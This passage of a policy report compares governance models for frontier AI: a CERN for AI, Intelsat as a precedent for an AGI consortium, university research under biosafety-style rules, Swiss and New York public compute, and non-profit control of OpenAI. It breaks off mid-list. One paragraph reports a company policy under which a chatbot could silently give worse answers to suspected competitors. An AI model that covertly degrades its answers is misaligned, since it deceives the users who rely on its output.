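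A board of political representatives would control the institution. It would appoint the executive director, set the terms of membership and approve important decisions about scaling up and releasing models. The director would run daily operations. Votes could depend partly on how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Two boards of independent experts would advise. The founding members would be EU and neighbouring states, together with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Later members could join at a lower tier without access to sensitive work.

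The proposal by Petropoulos and colleagues keeps CERN's idea of pooling national money but drops much of the rest. They leave scientists off the board because they think AI is so political that a neutral-looking board would only invite covert influence. They also give up equal votes and reject a founding treaty as too slow, preferring a "joint undertaking", a type of EU body that can mix public and private money and set its own terms of employment. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking for supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas CERN needed more than two and a half years to get from a provisional agreement to a treaty in force. EuroHPC is mixed evidence for this model, though, because in 2023 it still had only 36 staff, which it blamed on the difficulty of recruiting specialists.

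The blueprint also departs from CERN's duty to publish. The institution would release its models openly at first, license the weights to vetted companies once models became too dangerous for open release, and run the most dangerous models only on its own computers. This seems unavoidable, since publishing a dangerous model's weights could do harm, unlike publishing the mass of a particle. But a board of politicians would have to choose who gets the weights while companies in their own countries lobbied for them, a kind of decision CERN's Council has never had to make.

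### What €35 billion buys

The think tank puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres, an estimate it takes from *CERN for AI* by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues. CERN's budget is about 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year, so the AI laboratory would spend seven or eight times as much.

The blueprint came out in January 2025, a week after OpenAI and its partners announced $100 billion for American data centres. It cited DeepSeek as an encouraging example, because DeepSeek had just come close to the leading labs with far less money. The leading labs' costs have since risen enormously. The blueprint's entire three-year budget would pay for about a year of Anthropic's compute and related infrastructure at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 alone are larger than that budget.

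These figures exaggerate the gap in research, because the companies use much of their compute to serve customers. But AI chips last about four years, and Petropoulos and colleagues admit that the initial sum could not sustain the institution for long. The institution would probably be well equipped but behind the leading developers, with little influence on them. That may be good enough for research on reliability, much of which does not require the best model.

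### What the Commission launched

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission has since compared two programmes to CERN. AI Gigafactories are large computing centres in different parts of Europe, and AI for Science is mostly a set of grant competitions within the EU's existing research fund. In November 2026 von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. This is as much money as the think tank wanted, but it pays for computing centres and not for a common research programme.

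Hoos and Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, accuse the Commission of playing with words. They attribute CERN's success to six things:

- a treaty between states;
- independence from companies, single countries and bodies such as the Commission, with public funding only;
- a council with both scientific and political delegates;
- large, stable funding over decades;
- a single site;
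- scientists who come from all over Europe and later take their knowledge home.

Hoos and Irgens are not neutral, since they want such a laboratory for their own field, but they are right that the Commission's programmes have almost none of these features. The think tank's blueprint would also fail their test, because it has no treaty, accepts private money and seats no scientists on its board. Hoos and Irgens's list also omits the ban on military work and the duty to publish, which do the most to make CERN easy to share, so a laboratory could have all six features and still do secret work for armies.

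Comparing an AI laboratory to Airbus avoids some of this trouble. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) presents a proposal by the economist Diane Coyle and three co-authors for a joint public-private frontier laboratory. It is intended to serve Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea, rather than the United States or China. European governments created Airbus because none of their aircraft makers could match Boeing alone, and it is now the world's largest aerospace manufacturer. Airbus sells its products, as an AI laboratory probably would, and nobody expects it to publish its designs.

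Airbus is a less encouraging precedent for how quickly a new developer could catch up. It took about three decades to deliver as many airliners as Boeing, and it could sell the same design for many years in the meantime. AI models lose value so quickly that a late entrant has little time to recover its costs. Airbus also gave European governments no control over Boeing. An Airbus for AI would be one more developer in the race, though it would have a better claim to represent the public.

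### Intelsat and COMSAT

Intelsat is a more promising precedent in one respect, because the country with the technological lead joined and accepted some limits. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford.

In 1960 AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on American telephone service, told regulators that it planned a global satellite system. The Kennedy administration expected AT&T to serve only rich countries, and it wanted a quick success in the space race that would also impress poorer countries. In 1962 Congress therefore authorised a new private company, COMSAT, to build a global system together with other countries. Telecommunications carriers held half of its shares and the public held the other half. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

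Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed the agreement that created Intelsat. COMSAT was the American member and also managed Intelsat. It prepared the budgets, recommended which satellites to use and hired the contractors who designed and built them. The members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to what each had paid. They ran their own ground stations and could use inventions from the jointly funded contracts without paying royalties. Intelsat was therefore mainly a joint owner and buyer, and most of the research was done elsewhere. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969.

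### One vote under the 1964 rules

An Intelsat member's votes matched its quota, which was its percentage share of the investment. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the original quotas.

| Member | Quota (%) |
|---|---|
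| United States (COMSAT) | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |
| Twelve smaller European members | 9.9 |

The governing committee was supposed to aim for unanimity, and usually achieved it. Otherwise, ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, which COMSAT could supply alone. On fourteen matters of greater importance, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5.

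Suppose COMSAT wants to award a large contract for the first satellites and every European member objects. COMSAT needs 12.5 votes beyond its own 61.0, for a total of 73.5. Canada, Australia and Japan support the proposal with 3.75, 2.75 and 2.0 votes, which brings the total to 69.5, four short. COMSAT can offer France something in return for its 6.1 votes, or it can wait. Sixty days after the proposal, the required margin falls from 12.5 to 8.5. This lowers the threshold to 69.5, which COMSAT and its three supporters already have, so the contract is approved.

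The lower margin applied only to the type of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches, and only during the system's first two phases. It meant that a united Europe could delay the system but not stop it. The Europeans also could not prevent a meeting by staying away, because the quorum rule used the same margin of 8.5. Without the United States, the other members had 39 votes and could pass nothing.

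Later members could take up to 17% of the votes in total, and everyone else's quota would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall to 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6%, still a majority. (MacAskill and Hadshar give the starting share as 60.1% and the floor as 50.5%, but a 60.1% share would have fallen to 49.9%.) The combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan would shrink to 7.1%, while the margin stayed at 8.5. As Intelsat grew, COMSAT kept its majority but needed votes from more members to reach the margin.

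### How the bargain ended

European governments accepted these terms because they lacked the technology to build a rival system, and because the United States promised to renegotiate. The new agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the satellites, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat over the following six years. It also let members set up separate regional systems under certain conditions. Intelsat then lost business to domestic satellites, regional satellites and finally fibre-optic cables. Its members privatised it in 2001, when the Cold War was over and rich countries had plenty of alternatives.

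For more than a decade, however, Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications. This depended at least as much on the United States' power to refuse launches as on the Intelsat agreement. Only the superpowers could launch such satellites, and in 1965 a US presidential memorandum banned American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. Europe developed its own launcher, Ariane, in 1979, and its regional satellite system was operating a few years later.

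### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar propose Intelsat as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental tasks. They argue that no international project will get far unless the United States wants it, which is hard to dispute because American companies dominate frontier development. They add that AGI will have mainly commercial uses, so a business consortium is a better model than a physics laboratory or the Manhattan Project.

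Intelsat proves the next premise, that states can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance, although it is only one case. But Intelsat's task was to deploy satellites as fast and as widely as possible. An AGI project would sometimes have to hold back a profitable model or stop work for months, and nothing in Intelsat's history suggests that a consortium is good at such restraint.

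They also argue that the United States gained more by sharing than it would have alone. In the 1960s it needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and to allow ground stations on their territory. For AI, it depends on the Dutch company ASML for chipmaking machines and on Taiwan's TSMC for chips. This part of the argument is stronger for AI than it was for satellites, at least until the United States can make enough advanced chips of its own.

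Finally, a few allies can agree quickly if they leave the hardest questions for later. The Intelsat agreement came only two years after Congress created COMSAT. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that it came quickly partly because Europe had little bargaining power, and that stronger allies might hold out for better terms.

A more serious difficulty is that the promise to renegotiate must be credible. Everyone expected America's lead in satellites to shrink, so Europe risked little by waiting. If AGI kept making the leading country stronger, the United States would have no reason to give up control later, and its allies could not force it to. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that growing American dominance could make the United States less willing to accept such a trade.

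In 2025 they took no position on whether an international project was desirable. Forethought's 2026 note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively supports one and includes a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that follow the rules, and the project would sell the remaining 23% to later members, including companies.

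A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give a model or whether to release its weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Together, the nine founders would have 67% of the votes, just enough to meet the first requirement. The balance of power would depend heavily on how the project counted shares owned by companies, which could not vote. If companies bought the full 23% available to them and those shares were excluded from the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. The other founders could then block a major decision only if four of them withheld consent.

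The draft also postpones the permanent settlement until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first, by which time the members would already have made the most important decisions.

| | CERN | CERN for AI (Petropoulos and colleagues) | Intelsat in 1964 | Intelsat for AGI (2026 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | One per state | Partly by investment | By expected use; US 61% | By shares; US 52% |
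| Who does the research | Staff and visiting scientists | Partner institutions and in-house teams | Contractors | One or more AI companies under contract |
| Who gets the results | Everyone | Everyone, unless a model is too dangerous | Members | Members; restricted access for other countries that follow the rules |
| Research by outsiders | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Unrestricted, but the US blocked rival launches | Members ban frontier training; trade penalties for other countries |

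### The need for a monopoly

According to Forethought's 2026 note, the project would be valuable mostly because it would have at least a temporary monopoly on developing AGI and because no single country could use it to become a dictatorship. A monopoly would let the developers slow down at dangerous moments, when even a few months could matter a great deal. Without one, competition would push the project to hurry.

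Members would therefore ban frontier training outside the project. Non-member countries that also stopped frontier training would get cheap access to the project's models, a share of the equity and the right to trade in AI products. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

The obvious problem is that China might refuse to join. The proposal encourages it to join, though not as a founder, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. If China refused, the project would be in a much worse position than Intelsat was when the Soviet Union started a rival satellite system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik did Intelsat little harm because Intelsat's system worked just as well with a second one in orbit, but a second AGI project would bring back the race that the monopoly was supposed to end. Export controls on chips have not stopped China's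 developers, and wider trade penalties probably wouldn't either.

The military uses of AGI create a similar problem inside the alliance. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that AGI matters far more to armies than communications satellites did, and suggest limiting membership to countries that already share intelligence, so that members could more easily trust each other with secrets. But Intelsat worked partly because armed forces could build separate systems for classified messages. Allowing the Pentagon to train its own frontier models would end the monopoly, while barring it from doing so would make it rely on models that four foreign governments could withhold.

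MacAskill and Hadshar also acknowledge that governments played a much larger role in early satellite technology than they do in AI. AT&T had plans and an experimental satellite, but it needed a government rocket to launch anything. Today's AI developers already have the staff, the models and access to the chips. The 2026 note proposes hiring one or more of them and paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. It projects that the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and acknowledges that governments might find it hard to put so much into one project.

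Congress won the telephone companies' support in 1962 by offering them half of COMSAT. An equivalent offer to AI investors would cost far more, because a company without a contract would have to give up its main business. Anthropic's new shareholders would be unlikely to agree to that without compensation.

If the project succeeded, its monopoly on AGI would be dangerous because it would concentrate enormous power. The proposal would split the encrypted weights among the founders, if this proves technically possible, so that two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could use the model. It would also give every founder's leadership a switch to shut down the data centres. These precautions are sensible, but half of the data centres would be in the United States, and its allies would have to trust that the switches would still work if an American government decided to take over.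 The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio prefers a network of several laboratories.

### Inspectors or a laboratory

Some advocates of AI safety consider an international laboratory a distraction. They believe that the world lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. In their view, a new public laboratory would spend years catching up while the leading companies carried on, and merging those companies would be even harder than regulating them. They want states to agree first on limits that no developer may cross, and then to set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. The testing body that Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed would also examine models without building any.

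Enforcement provides a good argument against giving one project a monopoly. A project that forbids outside training must be able to detect it, so an Intelsat for AGI would need inspectors anyway. If inspectors could enforce a limit on every developer, the world would have much less need for a monopoly.

The nuclear precedent gives less support to the order of events. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and from the start it both promoted civilian nuclear technology and guarded against its misuse. Non-nuclear states that accepted inspections received access to that technology as part of the exchange. An international laboratory could offer AI models on similar terms, and could also work on problems that companies neglect.

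In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, recalls a student asking why a CERN for AI was controversial. He answered that it threatened some people's interests, but later decided that the main obstacle was the lack of a detailed plan that addressed doubts about feasibility and gave companies and countries reasons to join. In his own four-stage version, a growing coalition of companies and countries would first develop secure chips and data centres, then work on safety together and agree on how to proceed. It would build AI far beyond human ability and distribute the benefits only after completing those steps. He puts security first because thieves could otherwise steal whatever the partners achieved by pooling their knowledge.

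Brundage is probably only half right. The think tank's blueprint and Forethought's draft treaty are both detailed, but no government has adopted either. Both still lack a convincing reason for the leading companies, or China, to give up their own projects.

The first stage of his plan does not depend on solving that problem. It includes tamper-resistant chips that can report their location. An international laboratory would want these for its own security, and inspectors could use them to find undeclared training. Governments could fund this work now, before deciding whether they want a laboratory.

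## Universities under regulation

A government could also leave frontier research to universities and regulate it. University scientists would train and study the most capable models, and an authority outside the universities would decide which experiments they may run and what they may publish. Neither the universities nor the authority would have shareholders.

Universities do a great deal of AI research today, but with little compute and few special rules. An American professor generally needs a committee's permission to add a gene to a dangerous virus, but not to train a language model. Few professors can get enough chips, and academia on its own produced only one of the 95 notable models of 2025. To do frontier research under regulation, universities would need much more compute and would have to accept much closer supervision.

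### Biosafety committees

Biologists have long worked under such supervision. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on some gene-splicing experiments. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, issued rules for doing such experiments safely. If an institution receives any NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA, the current guidelines cover all such research there, whoever pays for it.

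Each institution must set up a biosafety committee of at least five people who together can judge the risks. At least two members, such as local health officials, must come from outside the institution and represent the surrounding community. Members may not review projects they work on or have a direct financial interest in. Since June 2025, institutions have had to post the committee's minutes online, and NIH has published the members' names, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025).

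A scientist first places the organism in one of four risk groups, which run from harmless to seriously dangerous and usually untreatable. A committee then checks this assessment, the laboratory and the staff's training, and approves a level of containment. The permission a scientist needs depends on the experiment.

| Experiment | What the scientist needs |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe resistance to a drug, if this could make a disease harder to control and the microbe is not known to acquire the resistance naturally | Approval from NIH's director, after at least 15 days of public comment, and from the committee |
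| Cloning genes for the most lethal toxins, such as botulinum | Approval from an NIH office and the committee |
| Transferring genes into human volunteers | Approval from the committee and any other regulator with authority |
| Adding genes to microbes that cause human disease | Approval from the committee |
| Some low-risk work, such as breeding certain genetically modified mice | Notice to the committee when the work starts |

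If the guidelines do not explicitly cover an experiment, the committee cannot let it start until NIH decides what containment the experiment needs. AI developers have no comparable default and may try almost anything that no rule forbids.

An institution must report violations and significant accidents to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures to dangerous organisms immediately. NIH can suspend or end its funding for the offending project and for other genetic research at the same institution. It can also require its prior approval for every such project there. One careless laboratory can therefore cause others at the university to lose their grants, which gives the whole university a reason to monitor it.

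This penalty means little to a company that takes no NIH money, and the guidelines only encourage such companies to comply. The leading AI developers don't depend on government research grants either, so copying the guidelines for AI would restrain universities, which are behind, but not the companies that lead the field. A government that wanted universities to do the frontier research would also need a law requiring companies to hold a licence for it.

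In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed a replacement for the current system that would also cover natural pathogens and require institutions to post all their incident reports online. The proposal would let a single committee member approve certain lower-risk experiments on behalf of the rest. A committee reviewing AI research would need a similar rule, since a research group can run thousands of small training experiments a year and almost all of them are harmless.

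### The 2026 ban on dangerous experiments

Biosafety committees mostly decide how to do an experiment safely, but a newer American policy aims to stop some experiments altogether. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in ways that could have serious consequences for society. Examples include making a virus spread more easily or resist a vaccine.

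A scientist whose project might cross this line must work with a university review body of at least five experts to analyse its risks and benefits. A single independent federal body then examines the project, normally within 90 days, and advises the agency that would fund it. If work already under way turns out to qualify as dangerous, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise or report this, both the scientist and the university can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years. The federal body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work carries no such risk.

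The duty to stop would suit AI well, because developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. A list of forbidden experiments would miss many of these capabilities. However, the policy has no track record yet, because agencies have until January 2027 to put it into practice. SEJ's news digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will cause confusion. Vague wording would probably cause more confusion in AI, where researchers have no agreed equivalent of a more transmissible virus.

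The policy also barely restricts purely computational work. A scientist may use software to design a new pathogen, unless the project involves a foreign country or organisation listed as a concern. The stricter rules apply once somebody proposes to make the pathogen. AI research has no such physical step before a design becomes dangerous. The nearest equivalent is a large training run, which a regulator could license in advance because it needs so many chips.

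### Los Alamos and Livermore

The University of California is a precedent on a much larger scale. It began managing Los Alamos for the US Army in 1943 and Livermore for the Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. For more than half a century, university employees designed every American nuclear warhead. Scientists who might have refused to join the Army or the civil service were often willing to work for a university, with its pensions and customs of open argument.

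The government was nevertheless the steward. The university official who signed the first contract did not know what Los Alamos was for. Congress paid for the work, and officials in Washington decided which weapons the laboratories should develop. The law on atomic secrets determined what the scientists could publish. The university had no say when Congress suspended nuclear testing in 1992.

The university could refuse to renew its contracts, and in 1990 most of the faculty members who voted on the question wanted it to, but its governing board renewed them. The government controlled who managed the laboratories. After security and accounting scandals at Los Alamos, the Energy Department opened the contract to competition, and since 2006 the university has managed the laboratory only in partnership with other organisations. It has shared the management of Livermore since 2007.

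The laboratories' scientists had more influence than the university did. In 1978 the two laboratory directors met President Carter to argue against a complete ban on nuclear testing, and one of them, Harold Agnew, later said they had changed Carter's mind. A state that owns a laboratory still depends on the laboratory's experts to explain what is possible, and those experts usually want the work to continue. An AI laboratory under the same kind of contract would probably have similar influence over any decision to pause.

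Los Alamos and Livermore are good evidence that a university can recruit and manage scientists for a government programme, but they provide little evidence about whether a university would use a steward's powers wisely, because the University of California never held those powers.

### What universities have built

Switzerland has gone furthest towards a university-built language model. Its two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the material in languages other than English.

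The team used only openly available text. If a website's owner had asked AI crawlers before the end of January 2025 to stay away, the team also removed pages collected from that site in earlier years. During training, the model received no feedback on a selection of the tokens, which largely prevented it from reciting its training data word for word, even passages it had seen 128 times. The team published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions of the models and the scripts needed to rebuild the dataset.

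Training the larger version took about 6 million chip-hours on up to 4,096 chips, or 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a large project for a university, but OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied as many chip-hours in about three and a half hours.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with other models that anyone can download, including Llama from Meta, Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba, and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. The Allen Institute is an American non-profit that also publishes its data and code.

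| Test (score in %) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Common sense in many languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming, best of ten attempts (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |

Apertus did well on its makers' main priority, the range of languages. In mathematics it scored about half as high as company models of similar size, which were behind the frontier by then. The team points out that most of the other models had extra training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, while Apertus did not. OLMo beat Apertus in mathematics with fewer than half as many parameters, so money does not fully explain the gap.

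The Swiss institutions released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. It keeps its predecessor's two sizes (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026) but also accepts images and sound, reasons better and can use software tools. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive documents with Apertus, and a newsroom in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", which seems a fair description of what a university model is currently good for.

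New York has chosen to provide computers and let researchers decide how to use them. Empire AI, founded in 2024, is a consortium of ten universities and research institutions with more than $500 million in public and private funding. Up to $340 million of that is state capital funding, according to CNYBJ, a business newspaper. Its first machine, Alpha, supported more than 130 projects in fields from neuroscience to climate science, according to Empire AI's *Who We Are*. The second, Beta, cost $40 million and has eleven times Alpha's capacity for training AI. The Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) calls it the most powerful academic research computer in the country. The consortium expects to finish a permanent computing centre in Buffalo by the end of 2027.

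In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent the equivalent of Beta's cost on compute and related infrastructure about every nine hours, and the equivalent of Empire AI's entire funding in less than five days. More than 300 projects are waiting to use Beta, and dividing its cost among them gives about $130,000 each.

Sharing a computer this way is good for science, and the federal government's National AI Research Resource works similarly. But training a frontier model requires one team to take over most of a machine for months while everyone else waits. The Swiss centre did this for Apertus, using at least 2,048 chips at a time for the larger version. An American consortium would have to persuade ten institutions and hundreds of professors to accept such an arrangement.

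### Publication and secrecy

Universities reward people for publishing, and Apertus could be published in full because it was too weak to help an attacker much. A frontier model could help an attacker more, and nobody can take back its weights after release.

A regulator has far more control before an experiment than after it. In 2011, for example, two university teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, modified bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. By the time a US advisory board became involved, the scientists had created the viruses and presented some results at a conference. The board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details but changed its mind a few months later, and both papers appeared in 2012.

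The 2026 policy applies this lesson only partly. It allows the government to make safeguards a condition of funding, including strict cybersecurity and a warning to journals before scientists submit a paper. But the U.S. Government only suggests that journals "should consider" their own review procedures. This may be enough when the dangerous result is a description that another laboratory would need skill and equipment to use, but not when it is a set of model weights, which a thief can copy and run.

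Secrecy also conflicts with university life. Graduate students need publications to get jobs, and many of the best AI students in the United States are foreign citizens who could not get a security clearance. American universities that do secret work usually keep it at separate sites with guards and cleared staff, as MIT does at its Lincoln Laboratory. A university that had to protect frontier weights would probably do the same, and the site would resemble Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory much more than a computer science department.

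A compromise would be to hold the weights at a secure site, let approved researchers from many universities study the model there, and allow them to publish most of what they find. This would preserve much of the value of academic safety research, which often shows that a model or a test is worse than its makers believed. Someone would still have to review papers that explain how to build a more capable model. Yoshua Bengio, who favours non-profit laboratories, accepts that some of this research must stay confidential.

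### Industry money

Only a government or the technology industry could give a university enough money to train frontier models. Industry already has an advantage because it employs many of the leading researchers and makes the chips. A company that paid for a university's computers could influence which questions its professors studied without asking them to change a result.

The NIH guidelines apply to the whole institution, so a private sponsor cannot avoid them by paying for an experiment itself. The 2026 policy is weaker on this point. It requires a university that receives federal money to report privately funded gain-of-function work every year, but it bans only federal support for such work, and the U.S. Government admits that stopping work without federal funding would take new legislation.

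Conflict-of-interest rules also have a gap. A biosafety committee must exclude a member who has a financial interest in a project, but the university itself may have an interest too. If an AI company offered a university $1 billion for a computing centre, the university would still appoint the committee that reviews the company's experiments, and the two outside members could easily be outvoted. A national review body with its own budget, like the one for gain-of-function research but with power to refuse permission, would be harder to influence.

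### Konwinski's research commons

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, a July 2026 essay, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, responds to the problem of scale by proposing a "research commons". It would bring together scientists from many institutions and give them frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Konwinski concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest private laboratories, but argues that scarcity could lead to new designs and safety methods that those laboratories overlook.

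The history of AI partly supports this argument. Researchers at the University of Montreal developed the attention mechanism, which lets a model focus on the relevant parts of a text, and language models still depend on it. Stanford researchers later found a much faster way to compute it, which companies quickly adopted. Neither discovery needed a giant computer. However, a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing it at that scale requires a large computer.

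Konwinski also objects that a few companies now decide who may work at the frontier. He cites a policy under which Anthropic's product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but scientists who depend on a company's model have to trust that nothing similar is happening to them. A commons would remove this problem if it had its own models instead of relying on companies for access.

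Konwinski defends openness by arguing that "Safety is error correction", and that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly point out mistakes. This is a good reason to publish tests, failures and safety methods, but a weaker reason to publish the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, since medicine and aviation learned from accidents that killed a limited number of people. He does not want openness at all costs, but he doesn't say who in the commons would decide what to withhold.

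Companies would also read everything the commons published. A better training method would help OpenAI and Google at least as much as the universities, because the companies could use it on far more chips. A better safety method would help the companies too, which is probably the best reason to fund the commons.

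## Non-profit control of an AI developer

A research commons would probably be a non-profit organisation, like private American universities. Legally, this status guarantees something narrower than research that serves the public, though campaigners often treat it as a promise of such research.

### What the law secures

The non-distribution constraint still lets a non-profit charge market prices and pay high salaries. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the standard argument for the constraint in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Someone who pays for famine relief abroad cannot see whether the food arrives. An owner who could keep the leftover money would be tempted to deliver less food, and donors who knew this would stop giving. The managers of a non-profit have less reason to cheat because they cannot keep that money.

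Customers can judge whether a chatbot writes good code much more easily than whether its developer tested the chatbot properly before release, so Hansmann's argument applies better to safety than to product quality. The ban on distributing profits removes only one motive for haste, though. Managers of a non-profit may still want to be first, run a bigger organisation or earn a larger salary. Hansmann also acknowledged that a non-profit has trouble raising capital because it cannot sell shares.

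Charities must also pursue a charitable purpose, such as science or education, and use their assets for it permanently. A charity may sell its business, but only for a fair price, and the money must still serve its purpose. When the health insurer Blue Cross of California became a for-profit company in the 1990s, state officials made sure that more than $3 billion went to two new health foundations. A charity's purpose is usually too broad to determine many specific decisions. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could cite it to justify either releasing a model or withholding it.

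Shareholders can sue directors who betray them, but a charity has no owners, and courts seldom let members of the public, or even donors, sue its directors. Enforcement falls mainly to the state's attorney general, usually an elected official with many other duties. Attorneys general have the most influence when a charity wants to do something large and visible. For example, California's attorney general helped stop the sale of the .org internet registry to a private-equity firm in 2020. Attorneys general are much less likely to notice a charity that slowly neglects its purpose.

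Several kinds of company resemble charities but work differently.

| Form | Can investors profit? | Who chooses the directors? | Who can sue over the mission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | No | Usually the existing directors | Mainly the attorney general |
| Public benefit corporation | Yes | Shareholders | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Company controlled by a charitable foundation | Yes | The foundation | The attorney general, against the foundation |
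| Company with a purpose trust | Yes | The trust, for some or all seats | Whoever the trust's terms allow |

Shareholders who own 2% of a Delaware public benefit corporation, or $2 million of its stock if it is listed, can sue its directors for failing to weigh the public purpose, according to a guide to Anthropic's governance by the software firm SoftwareSeni. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its share sale (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), so owning about a millionth of the company is enough. People who own no shares cannot bring such a suit, even if a model harms them, and Delaware law protects directors who made an informed decision in which they had no personal interest.

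A foundation can control a company without making it more cautious. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark holds about 77% of the votes in the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. In late 2025 it replaced most of the company's board because it wanted the company to respond faster after losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity. Its founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million in donations over the following years. At first the directors chose their own successors, controlled the money and could halt any project, but they have not held all three powers at once since.

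By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for compute. Elon Musk, a co-founder and the largest early donor, wanted control of a for-profit version, did not get it, and left the board in 2018. The next year OpenAI created a "capped-profit" subsidiary. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would belong to the original non-profit. The non-profit's board still chose its own members and governed the subsidiary, and most board members could not hold a stake in the subsidiary.

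OpenAI's directors still had the formal power to halt a release, but the money now came from investors, above all Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by 2023. The board also could not stop a release it did not know about, and Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said that it learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving few details. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

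The directors had every legal power they needed. They lost because staff and computing power could move to Microsoft, while the charity could keep little beyond its name and legal rights. The episode is weaker evidence about whether a board can halt a release, because the dispute was over Altman's honesty, and a board that explained itself might have kept more of the staff. According to Fortune (2026), former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board had concluded in 2024 that his conduct did not require his removal, and Altman regained his board seat.

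### The 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control of the business. It dropped this plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both attorneys general accepted a different plan that October. The business became a public benefit corporation without a cap on profits, and the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, worth some $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest.

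The attorneys general set conditions:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
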